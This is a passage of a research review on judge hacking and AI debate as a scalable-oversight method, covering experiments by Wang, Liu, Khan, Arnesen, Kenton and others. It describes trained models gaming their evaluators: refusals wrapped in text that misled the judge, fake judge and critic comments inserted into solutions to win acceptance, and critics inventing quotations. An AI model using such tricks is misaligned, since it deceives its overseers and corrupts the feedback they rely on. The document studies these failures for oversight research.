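Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how soon judge hacking sets in. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A frozen judge read each solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, and its preference for "yes" became the reward. Wang tried 12 pairings of the two models with eight judges, nearly all of them at least as large as the model they judged. The judges had no special training, and no opponent criticised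 the solutions.

The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings.

| Judge of the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
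| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so it could have learned something from a sound reward. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, so a bad judge can't fully explain its lack of progress.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated the share of the remaining room for error that training had used up,

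h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and F₀ is that share at the start. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has h = 0.5. Against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller model reached that level after about 26 training steps of 64 answers each. That comes to some 1,650 verdicts, almost exactly the number of human verdicts that Arnesen and colleagues spent on building a judge.

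The pace of hacking may depend on the gap in ability between judge and model, or on the quality of the judge alone. Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones tended to end up with less hacking (rank correlation −0.69). In a comparison chosen in advance, the smaller model fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, although the first pairing had the wider gap. This favors judge quality as the explanation, but twelve pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. Judge size alone is also a poor guide, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with h anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

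Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts might slow this down, as it did for the crude tricks in the preliminary debate experiments, or it might speed it up. Wang cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models trained to check mathematics can still be hacked even when they are more accurate, especially after fine-tuning. The 2026 experiments on debate training address the separate question of whether an opponent slows this down.

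### Judges that reason first

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested fine-tuned judges under this kind of pressure. They updated Gao and colleagues' design by using a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of people. It scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples, a hundred times as many as Arnesen and colleagues had. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others had learned to write out their reasoning first by imitating gpt-oss-120b.

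The judges that answered immediately all failed. Every model trained against them ended with near-maximum scores from its own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set would not have predicted which judges failed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning from 42 to 88, or to 90 with scoring guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against either version learned to exploit it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 86, yet models trained against it also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoning at length both seemed necessary. Reasoning judges that had not imitated gpt-oss-120b failed like the others, and judges that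 used about 980 tokens per verdict did better than those that used about 43.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had earned its high scores by refusing requests and surrounding the refusals with text that misled the evaluator into approving them. The strategy worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as evaluator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on a public creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

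A close copy of a labeller evidently shares the labeller's blind spots, and a model trained against the copy can find them. More human labels would likewise bring a judge closer to human verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

### The factor-of-two limit

Auditing a trained model requires true labels. Developers would like to have a model judge do most of the evaluation and use only a few true labels to correct it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can save at most half the true labels when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering.

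The standard correction works as follows. The judge scores a large number N of answers, people find the true scores of another n, and the judge scores those as well. The estimate is

average judge score on the N answers + average of (true score − judge score) on the n answers.

If the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers, and accepts six points too many on the labelled sample, the estimate is 79%. This removes the judge's bias on average, and an adjustable weight on the judge's scores ensures that a bad judge does no harm. What remains is the random error in measuring the bias, and that shrinks only with more true labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased method of this kind can stretch the true labels by more than a factor of

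1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of them. The most helpful judge of that accuracy catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs about 560 true labels instead of 1,000. If the judge instead catches five of the wrong answers and rejects five right ones, ρ² drops to 0.20 and the developer still needs about 800. A good model makes few mistakes, so they are hard to detect with a judge that makes just as many.

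The proof assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the developer labels a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. Letting the judge give probabilities helps a little, but the same limit holds for the standard correction. In tests on two benchmarks, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts never doubled the effective number of labels, except when a leading model judged a far weaker one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds into the estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. A developer who already knows something about those rates can use fewer labels, although judge hacking changes the rates during training.

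The limit applies only to labels used for auditing, where a model is measured rather than rewarded. Arnesen and colleagues could draw twelve rewards from each human verdict because rewards can help even when they are somewhat biased.

A debate transcript could raise the limit by making the judge more accurate than the model it assesses. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's errors, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could make a set of human labels as useful as one up to four times its size. Dorner and colleagues note that their result may not hold for tasks where judging is much easier than answering, and debate is meant to create such tasks.

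Figures from Arnesen and colleagues allow a rough check. Before self-play training, their debater picked the correct answer 66% of the time when it could choose which answer to defend. The judge, reading debates on the same questions, was right on 82.5% of those the debater had answered correctly and 65.7% of the rest, or about 77% overall. The judge therefore made about two thirds as many errors as the debater, which raises the maximum factor from 2 to about 2.9. But that maximum assumes the most helpful pattern of errors. With the actual pattern, ρ² is about 0.23 and the factor is 1.3, so an audit that needed 1,000 true labels without the judge would still need about 770 with it. Using the judge's probabilities might improve on that slightly. The comparison also favors debate, because the debater was a small model that had not been trained to answer questions, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo,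 was much stronger.

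## Does the judge grow more accurate as debaters are trained to win?

Debate training rewards a model for winning, and a model can become better at winning without making the judge more accurate. In self-play, both sides improve together. If training helps the honest and dishonest sides equally, the judge hears more persuasive arguments from both and makes as many mistakes as before. The judge becomes more accurate only if training helps the honest side more.

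The ratings that Khan and colleagues used make this condition exact. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, C for defending right answers and I for defending wrong ones. When a debater meets a copy of itself, these ratings predict that

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. With no gap the judge is guessing, and with a gap of 200 points it is right 76% of the time. If a debater with a 200-point gap gained 300 points on both ratings, it would beat its earlier self about four times in five, but the judge's accuracy would stay at 76%.

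Four experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested whether the gap grows with skill. In all four, the experimenters used the reading test and assigned the sides. They built debaters of different skill and measured how often each one beat the others. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself and counted the judge's correct verdicts.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train its model Claude 2 to debate. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as the only attempt before theirs to train debaters for scalable oversight. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier trials had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The judge also started from a version of Claude 2. It scored each answer, and a debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other's. Anthropic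 trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others.

Debaters won more often after training, and picking the best of several speeches raised their ratings further. Anthropic trained the judge at the same time by showing it debates and their correct answers.

| Training of the judge | Accuracy with the debate | Accuracy with only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 steps | 74.7% | 66.0% |
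| 50 steps | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Averaged over all debaters, the accuracy of a judge that saw the debate rose by 4.6 points, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers did not improve. But this gain came from training the judge on known answers. No single version of the judge was noticeably more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. However, a dishonest debater misled the judge much more often when it had a higher rating than its opponent.

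Anthropic's researchers suspected that the judge's accuracy did not rise because the models of the time were not capable enough. The use of single speeches is an unlikely cause, because later experiments with single speeches did find a rise. A more likely cause is that the debates contained little that the judge could use, since it was only 6 to 11 points more accurate with them than without them. The debaters also quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, whereas in later experiments the better debaters quoted more. Accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so a single comparison could also easily have missed a small rise.

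### Selecting the most persuasive speech

In December 2023, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them or using information about which answers were correct. In best-of-N sampling, the debater wrote up to 32 versions of a speech. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, compared each version with a placeholder reply that only asserted the other answer, and the debater delivered the version that GPT-4-Turbo rated most convincing. In critique and refinement, a model with access to the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the speech.

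The researchers created 20 debaters by applying these methods in different strengths to versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Each debater met four opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The debaters differed widely in skill. When both used 16 candidates per speech, GPT-4-Turbo's rating was 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's, so it would be expected to win about 76% of their debates.

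Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating, so judge accuracy in self-play also rose. In the main comparison, which used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 candidates, the best model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any arguments and 92.5% when it could read the story. Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, although neither had helped select the speeches.

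It is less clear how much of this rise came from optimization. The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than either method did, so the trend across all 20 debaters partly shows that more capable models give more useful speeches. Comparing versions of the same model better isolates the effect of optimization. With Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose as best-of-N sampling made the debaters more persuasive, but GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped rising at 16 candidates. Arnesen and colleagues consider the link between skill and accuracy ambiguous for the strongest debaters.

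The benefit also depended on which model selected the speeches. When GPT-4-Base selected them and GPT-4-Turbo judged, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to debater skill. Selecting from 32 candidates applies little pressure compared with selecting from the 60,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the tournament covers only the beginning of such a curve.

Lone consultants showed the opposite trend. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive speeches for them, the consultants improved mostly at defending wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell. With 16 candidates per speech, the model judge was right only 54% of the time. The researchers argue that ordinary feedback training had already made the models good at defending the truth, so selection could improve their deceptive arguments more.

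Part of that fall is arithmetic, because half of the consultants defend a wrong answer and a judge that sides with most consultants must often be wrong. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants in more than 90% of cases, which limits its accuracy to at most 60%. A judge in a debate faces no such limit because it has to choose between two debaters.

Khan and colleagues also tested weaker debaters with human judges, who were less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than with GPT-4-Turbo. This fits the trend. But the judges' accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart. People and models seem to differ in what persuades them, so a trend measured with a model judge may not hold for people.

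### A rise without debate

Earlier in 2024, the New York University team that later ran the full self-play experiment tried a preliminary version with single speeches. It used four models based on Llama 2 and Mixtral, each with four levels of best-of-N sampling. The team trained three of the models only to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, and trained the fourth to win as well. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill, and the trend was noisy but statistically significant.

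The team then ran the same test with double consultancy, in which the models had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. Accuracy was about the same as with debate (p = 0.38 for the difference) and rose with skill at nearly the same rate. Better speeches helped the judge whether or not the models had trained against an opponent. If the team had compared debate only with single speeches judged in isolation, it could have wrongly attributed the rise in accuracy to debate.

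As lone consultants improved, the judge's accuracy with them stayed flat or rose slightly, unlike in the 2023 tournament. The team suspected that its judge explained the difference, since fine-tuning on human verdicts had stopped it from agreeing too readily.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

For the full experiment, published in September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues moved to two-turn debates. They first trained a small Llama 3 model, in a version with a context window long enough for a whole story, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 by people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. They mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its ability to follow instructions.

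The competitive stage applied a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method, to the pairs of alternative speeches from the branching debates. For speeches y₀ and y₁, the loss that training tries to reduce is

L = H(P, Q) + α·S.

P is the target, the strength with which the model should prefer y₀ given the two scores. Q is the preference that the model currently shows,

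Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d₀ − d₁))), where d = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the imitation model gives to it. The quantity d measures how much more likely training has made that speech. The larger the constant β, which is set to 0.5, the less the model has to move from its starting point to express a given preference.

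H is the cross-entropy between target and current preference,

H(P, Q) = −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q),

which is smallest when Q equals P. The last term, S, is the ordinary imitation loss on the better speech, with a small weight α of 0.005. Q depends only on the difference between d₀ and d₁, so a model could reach the target by making both speeches rarer, provided that the worse one became rarer still. The extra term encourages the model to make the better speech more likely.

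In the earlier example of two opening speeches, the target is 0.89. At the start, d₀ and d₁ are both zero, so Q is 0.5. Q reaches 0.89 when d₀ − d₁ is 4.2. At that point, the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse speech's is about 67 times its starting value, and the comparison stops raising it. Standard DPO uses only which speech scored higher. It sets the target P to 1, so it keeps raising the ratio even if the scores were 0.51 and 0.49.

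The size of the difference was useful. In a trial with one iteration of training, Arnesen and colleagues compared several ways of turning the judge's probability into a reward. Models trained on the logarithm or log-odds of that probability beat a model trained with standard DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. A model trained on the probability itself did best, beating the log and log-odds models in 59% and 58% of debates.

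Training ran for two iterations, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The imitation model produced the first batch of debates, and the model trained on that batch produced the second. The researchers then pooled all 15,024 pairs and trained again from the imitation model. Their results come from checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during this last run. The judge never learned from these debaters' speeches, so changes in its accuracy reflect changes in the debaters.

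### Four points of accuracy

Over the last run, the debater's win rate against the average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%. The final model beat the imitation model in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final model's debates than with the imitation model's. The judge's accuracy rose with debater skill both on questions the imitation model answered correctly and on those it got wrong.

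Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant with the same method. It persuaded the judge 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, with no visible effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell in the 2023 tournament, and the results differ partly because the consultants there became more persuasive. The strongest won more than 90% of the time, which is possible only if the judge makes many errors. At 50%, a judge could still be right about every consultant. The Llama consultant never became persuasive enough to show whether this judge's accuracy would also have fallen.

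The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for the rise in judge accuracy with debate training. The rise is four percentage points on 433 questions, or about 17 questions. If the judge had given one verdict per question for each model, and the only changes were 17 from wrong to right, a simple sign test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The researchers presumably pooled several debates per question or several checkpoints. Their result is strong evidence that accuracy rose on these questions, but weaker evidence that it would rise on new ones.

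The rise in judge accuracy is also small compared with the improvement in debating. The win rates imply that the final model's Elo rating was about 260 points above the imitation model's. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit the average of 77%, the rating gap between right and wrong answers grew by only about 40 points, from 190 to 230. This comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues decided each match by averaging two debates with the sides swapped, which stretches the Elo scale. Even so, most of what the model learned seems to have helped it defend wrong answers as well as right ones.

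### Both sides of the case

Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a lone consultant. The other two baselines show where those points come from, because they reuse the trained consultant's speeches and change only how the judge reads them. The researchers also split the questions by whether the imitation model chose the right answer when it could pick a side.

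| What the judge read | All questions | Model chose correctly | Model chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The second row is ensembled consultancy. The judge rates a consultant for each answer in separate sittings, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge gives 80% to the consultant who defends the right answer and 60% to the one who defends the wrong answer. The first verdict is correct and the second is a mistake. The second rating leaves 40% for the right answer, so the average is 60%, a correct verdict. Averaging adds four points. It corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious, and it helps when one answer has much stronger evidence than the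 other.

In double consultancy (the third row), the judge can also compare the two cases directly, which adds three points. Seven of the nine points therefore come from hearing a case for each answer, with no contact between the two sides.

Debate adds the last two points and changes two things at once. The debaters can read each other's opening speeches before they reply, and they have trained to beat an opponent. Almost all of debate's advantage over double consultancy comes from the questions that the imitation model got wrong, where debate leads by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 points on the rest. A developer would most want help with the questions the model got wrong, but they make up only a third of the test.

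To separate the two changes, Arnesen and colleagues trained further models for single-turn debates. Neither side can reply in such a debate, so debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore improved the speeches. This advantage did not appear in the team's preliminary experiment, but only one of the four models there had been trained to win.

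### Why replies did not help

Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the original theory that debate works because an opponent can expose a lie. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge gained nothing from their refutations.

One of their published transcripts suggests how both could happen. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who hopes to have many children there. The other says they want to make money, and quotes a grandfather who boasts of a hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation and repeats its own case. The judge can see that both quotations are genuine, but it cannot tell who has misread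 them because that depends on parts of the story it has never seen.

Debaters often fail to find and quote the passage that would settle the question, even when they are stronger models than Llama 3. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had picked poor quotations. Their model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, became significantly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds and it had more text to follow, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady.

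Replies may help a judge more if the judge has all the evidence but struggles with the reasoning, because that judge can check a step that a debater calls faulty. The reading test cannot show whether replies help such a judge more.

### What the debaters learned

The main visible change in the trained debaters was that they quoted more. By the end of training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation model's. The consultants quoted 70% less, although this trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first.

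Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent discourages tactics that persuade without evidence. An unsupported claim looks weaker next to a speech full of verified quotations, but a consultant has no opponent to give that speech. Repetition can persuade a judge that hears only one side whether or not the answer is true, so a consultant that learns to rely on it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

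Much of the rise in accuracy could come from debaters quoting more, which shows the judge more of the text. In the tournament of Khan and colleagues, the better debaters also used more verified quotations. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, and arguments without quotations gave worse results. Free argument evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. In Anthropic's experiment, the amount of quotation did not change during training, and accuracy did not rise with skill. This fits the same explanation, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

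If that is the main mechanism, further quotation would add little once both sides have quoted the decisive passages. The mechanism would also matter less when the judge already has all the evidence, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code.

To see whether the models had merely learned the habits of one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across the debate checkpoints, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters' improvements carried over almost completely to GPT-4o, but the consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked much less well on it than on the judge they trained with.

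This correlation is evidence against the narrowest form of judge hacking, where a model exploits the quirks of a single judge. The two judges may still share weaknesses that a model could exploit, because OpenAI built both. The correlation also concerns persuasion, so the judges could agree closely about which debater is better and still make the same mistakes about which answer is right.

### A related game with human checkers

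None of these experiments tracked human accuracy during training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did, using a different game. A model from the GPT-4 family solved school-level mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. Before each round, the researchers trained the verifier afresh to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They also gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to check each one. Over successive rounds, people checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and the model solved more problems. A model trained only to get the right answer solved even more, but people found its solutions harder to check. People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions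 fell from round to round, though that result comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. The method requires the right answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the model. Also in a pilot, the researchers rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to how debate training uses its judge, and human accuracy did not change significantly across rounds.

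### How far the trend extends

Only the 2024 self-play experiment found that judge accuracy rose as training continued against a fixed judge. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters' win rate rose from 31% to 67%, or about 1.5 percentage points per 100 Elo points. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would have raised accuracy further.

On this evidence, the line cannot be extended very far. People who read the whole story answer 89.1% of the hard questions correctly. To raise the judge's accuracy from 77% to that level at the same slope, a debater would have to beat the average checkpoint about 99% of the time. The final model beat it 67% of the time. The line may also bend, as Gao and colleagues' curves for reward models do.

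Changes to the judge produced gains of similar size with much less work. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 points by taking a majority vote over as few as three verdicts on the same debate. Showing it up to four example debates with the correct answers raised its accuracy by 6 points. The self-play training needed about 20,000 model verdicts to produce a 4-point gain. Combining these methods may not give the sum of their gains, since the judge in the self-play experiment had already learned from human verdicts. But a developer who wants more accurate verdicts should probably improve the judge first.

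The result is also limited because the small Llama debater argued before a much more capable judge, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. In the 2023 tournament, GPT-4-Turbo argued before the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and accuracy still rose with debater skill, though it was lower than with stronger judges. But those debaters only selected among their own speeches and were not trained against the judge. Debaters were not trained against a weaker judge until the reinforcement-learning experiments of 2026, in which the model also chose its own answers. Arnesen and colleagues let their model choose a side only before self-play, so their experiment does not show whether learning to win made the model itself more truthful.

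## Does reinforcement learning on debates improve the answers when a weaker model is the judge?

Debate improved the answers slightly in the main experiment to test this. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Its peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% when a critic attacked its solutions, 72.6% when the judge read the solutions alone, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The difference grew later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with debate and fell without it. Answers also improved in a smaller experiment from the same year, although the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct ones.

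### A debater that picks its own answer

The 2026 experiments, unlike the reading-test experiments, let the proposer choose its own answer, so their main outcome is answer accuracy. A developer would keep only the proposer's answer at deployment. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its pressure leads the proposer to better answers.

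One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash took both debating roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems, split evenly between training and validation, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

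Each player reasons privately and then writes a response, and the judge reads only the response. The proposer's reward is r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The judge has instructions to rule on the final answer, whatever it thinks of the reasoning. This makes the judge's task harder, because an answer can be right even when a step is flawed, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

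For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, generates any earlier turns once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. The debate then continues from each version to a verdict, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. About half of the training therefore goes into improving solutions and half into improving critiques. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

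### Two points of accuracy

Ground-truth training serves as an approximate upper limit. The share of the gap between the baseline and that limit that debate closed is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This share is much less certain than the accuracy figures used to calculate it. Kenton and colleagues ran ground-truth training only once, and the 95% interval for its peak accuracy starts at 75.85%. If the true peak were that low, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap. If debate's own peak were at the bottom of its interval, 73.69%, the share would be about 23%.

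The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, while each of the four debate runs had its own word limit or prompt. The researchers pooled the debate runs after checking that they behaved alike.

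The baseline, which used a weak judge and no critic, peaked 5.9 points above the judge's own score. Debate peaked 8.0 points above it, and ground-truth training 10.6. The baseline therefore achieved more than half of the 10.6-point margin, and adding the critic achieved about another fifth.

Comparing peak accuracies makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop, and would probably train the baseline past its peak. The accuracy that debate preserves after the peak therefore matters more in practice than the two points it adds to peak accuracy.

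### How the baseline went wrong

Kenton and colleagues track judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

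A hypothetical judge of 100 solutions, 70 of them right, shows why simple accuracy would be a poor alarm.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After the proposer hacks the judge | 69 | 27 | 72% | 0.20 |
| After the critic hacks the judge | 20 | 1 | 49% | 0.28 |

In the second row, the judge accepts nearly everything. Its accuracy falls by only eight points because most of the answers are right, but its MCC drops by more than half. The third row shows that MCC also falls when a judge becomes too harsh.

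In the baseline, MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With debate, MCC stayed level for much longer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that judged its own answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

In the baseline, the proposer's main trick was to write the verdict into its solution, using comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60% complete. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

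In one published example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives right after lunch, and counted 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it already, so the right answer is 704. After its solution, the proposer added invented remarks from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted 128.

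Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. When the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### Holding the critic in check

The proposer did not develop the baseline's tricks when it faced a critic. Inventing a concession probably helps little when a real critique follows. The proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

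The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, and based its answer on a case that required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic objected that this case cannot occur because the equation would have only one real root. The judge checked the point at length and rejected the answer. The critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these quibbles won only some votes and rarely a majority.

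The critic's instructions had little effect on any of this. The default prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by late in training. An alternative prompt, which told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour. The critic is rewarded (1 − r) only when the judge rejects the solution, and this incentive outweighed the prompt.

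The same pressure can also make a model more accurate when it starts out trying to mislead the judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions, both with and without a critic. Debate again kept the judge more reliable. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

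Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the judge favoured long responses. They report that in early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, and left the private reasoning unlimited. Critics still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. At 150 words the critic sometimes dominated the game, though answer accuracy held.

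The researchers believe that, with current models, a critic will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. The critic speaks second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Their main result therefore applies to a restricted game, in which 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

A further test suggests that the judge also limits how well the critic learns. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak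 Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a related problem in programming debates between models without debate training. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked the solution much less often when they were given a critique.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test how far debate can compensate for a poor judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems by itself. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. MCC fell least with the rebuttal and most in the baseline, and answer accuracy followed the same order. Answers were nearly as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and a critique alone.

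In that comparison, the weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but its MCC declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's. The researchers infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal didn't help, just as replies had not helped in the reading test. The gain with the weakened judge may come from the critic losing the last word rather than from the rebuttal's content, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

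With the weakened judge, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when it had a rebuttal to read.

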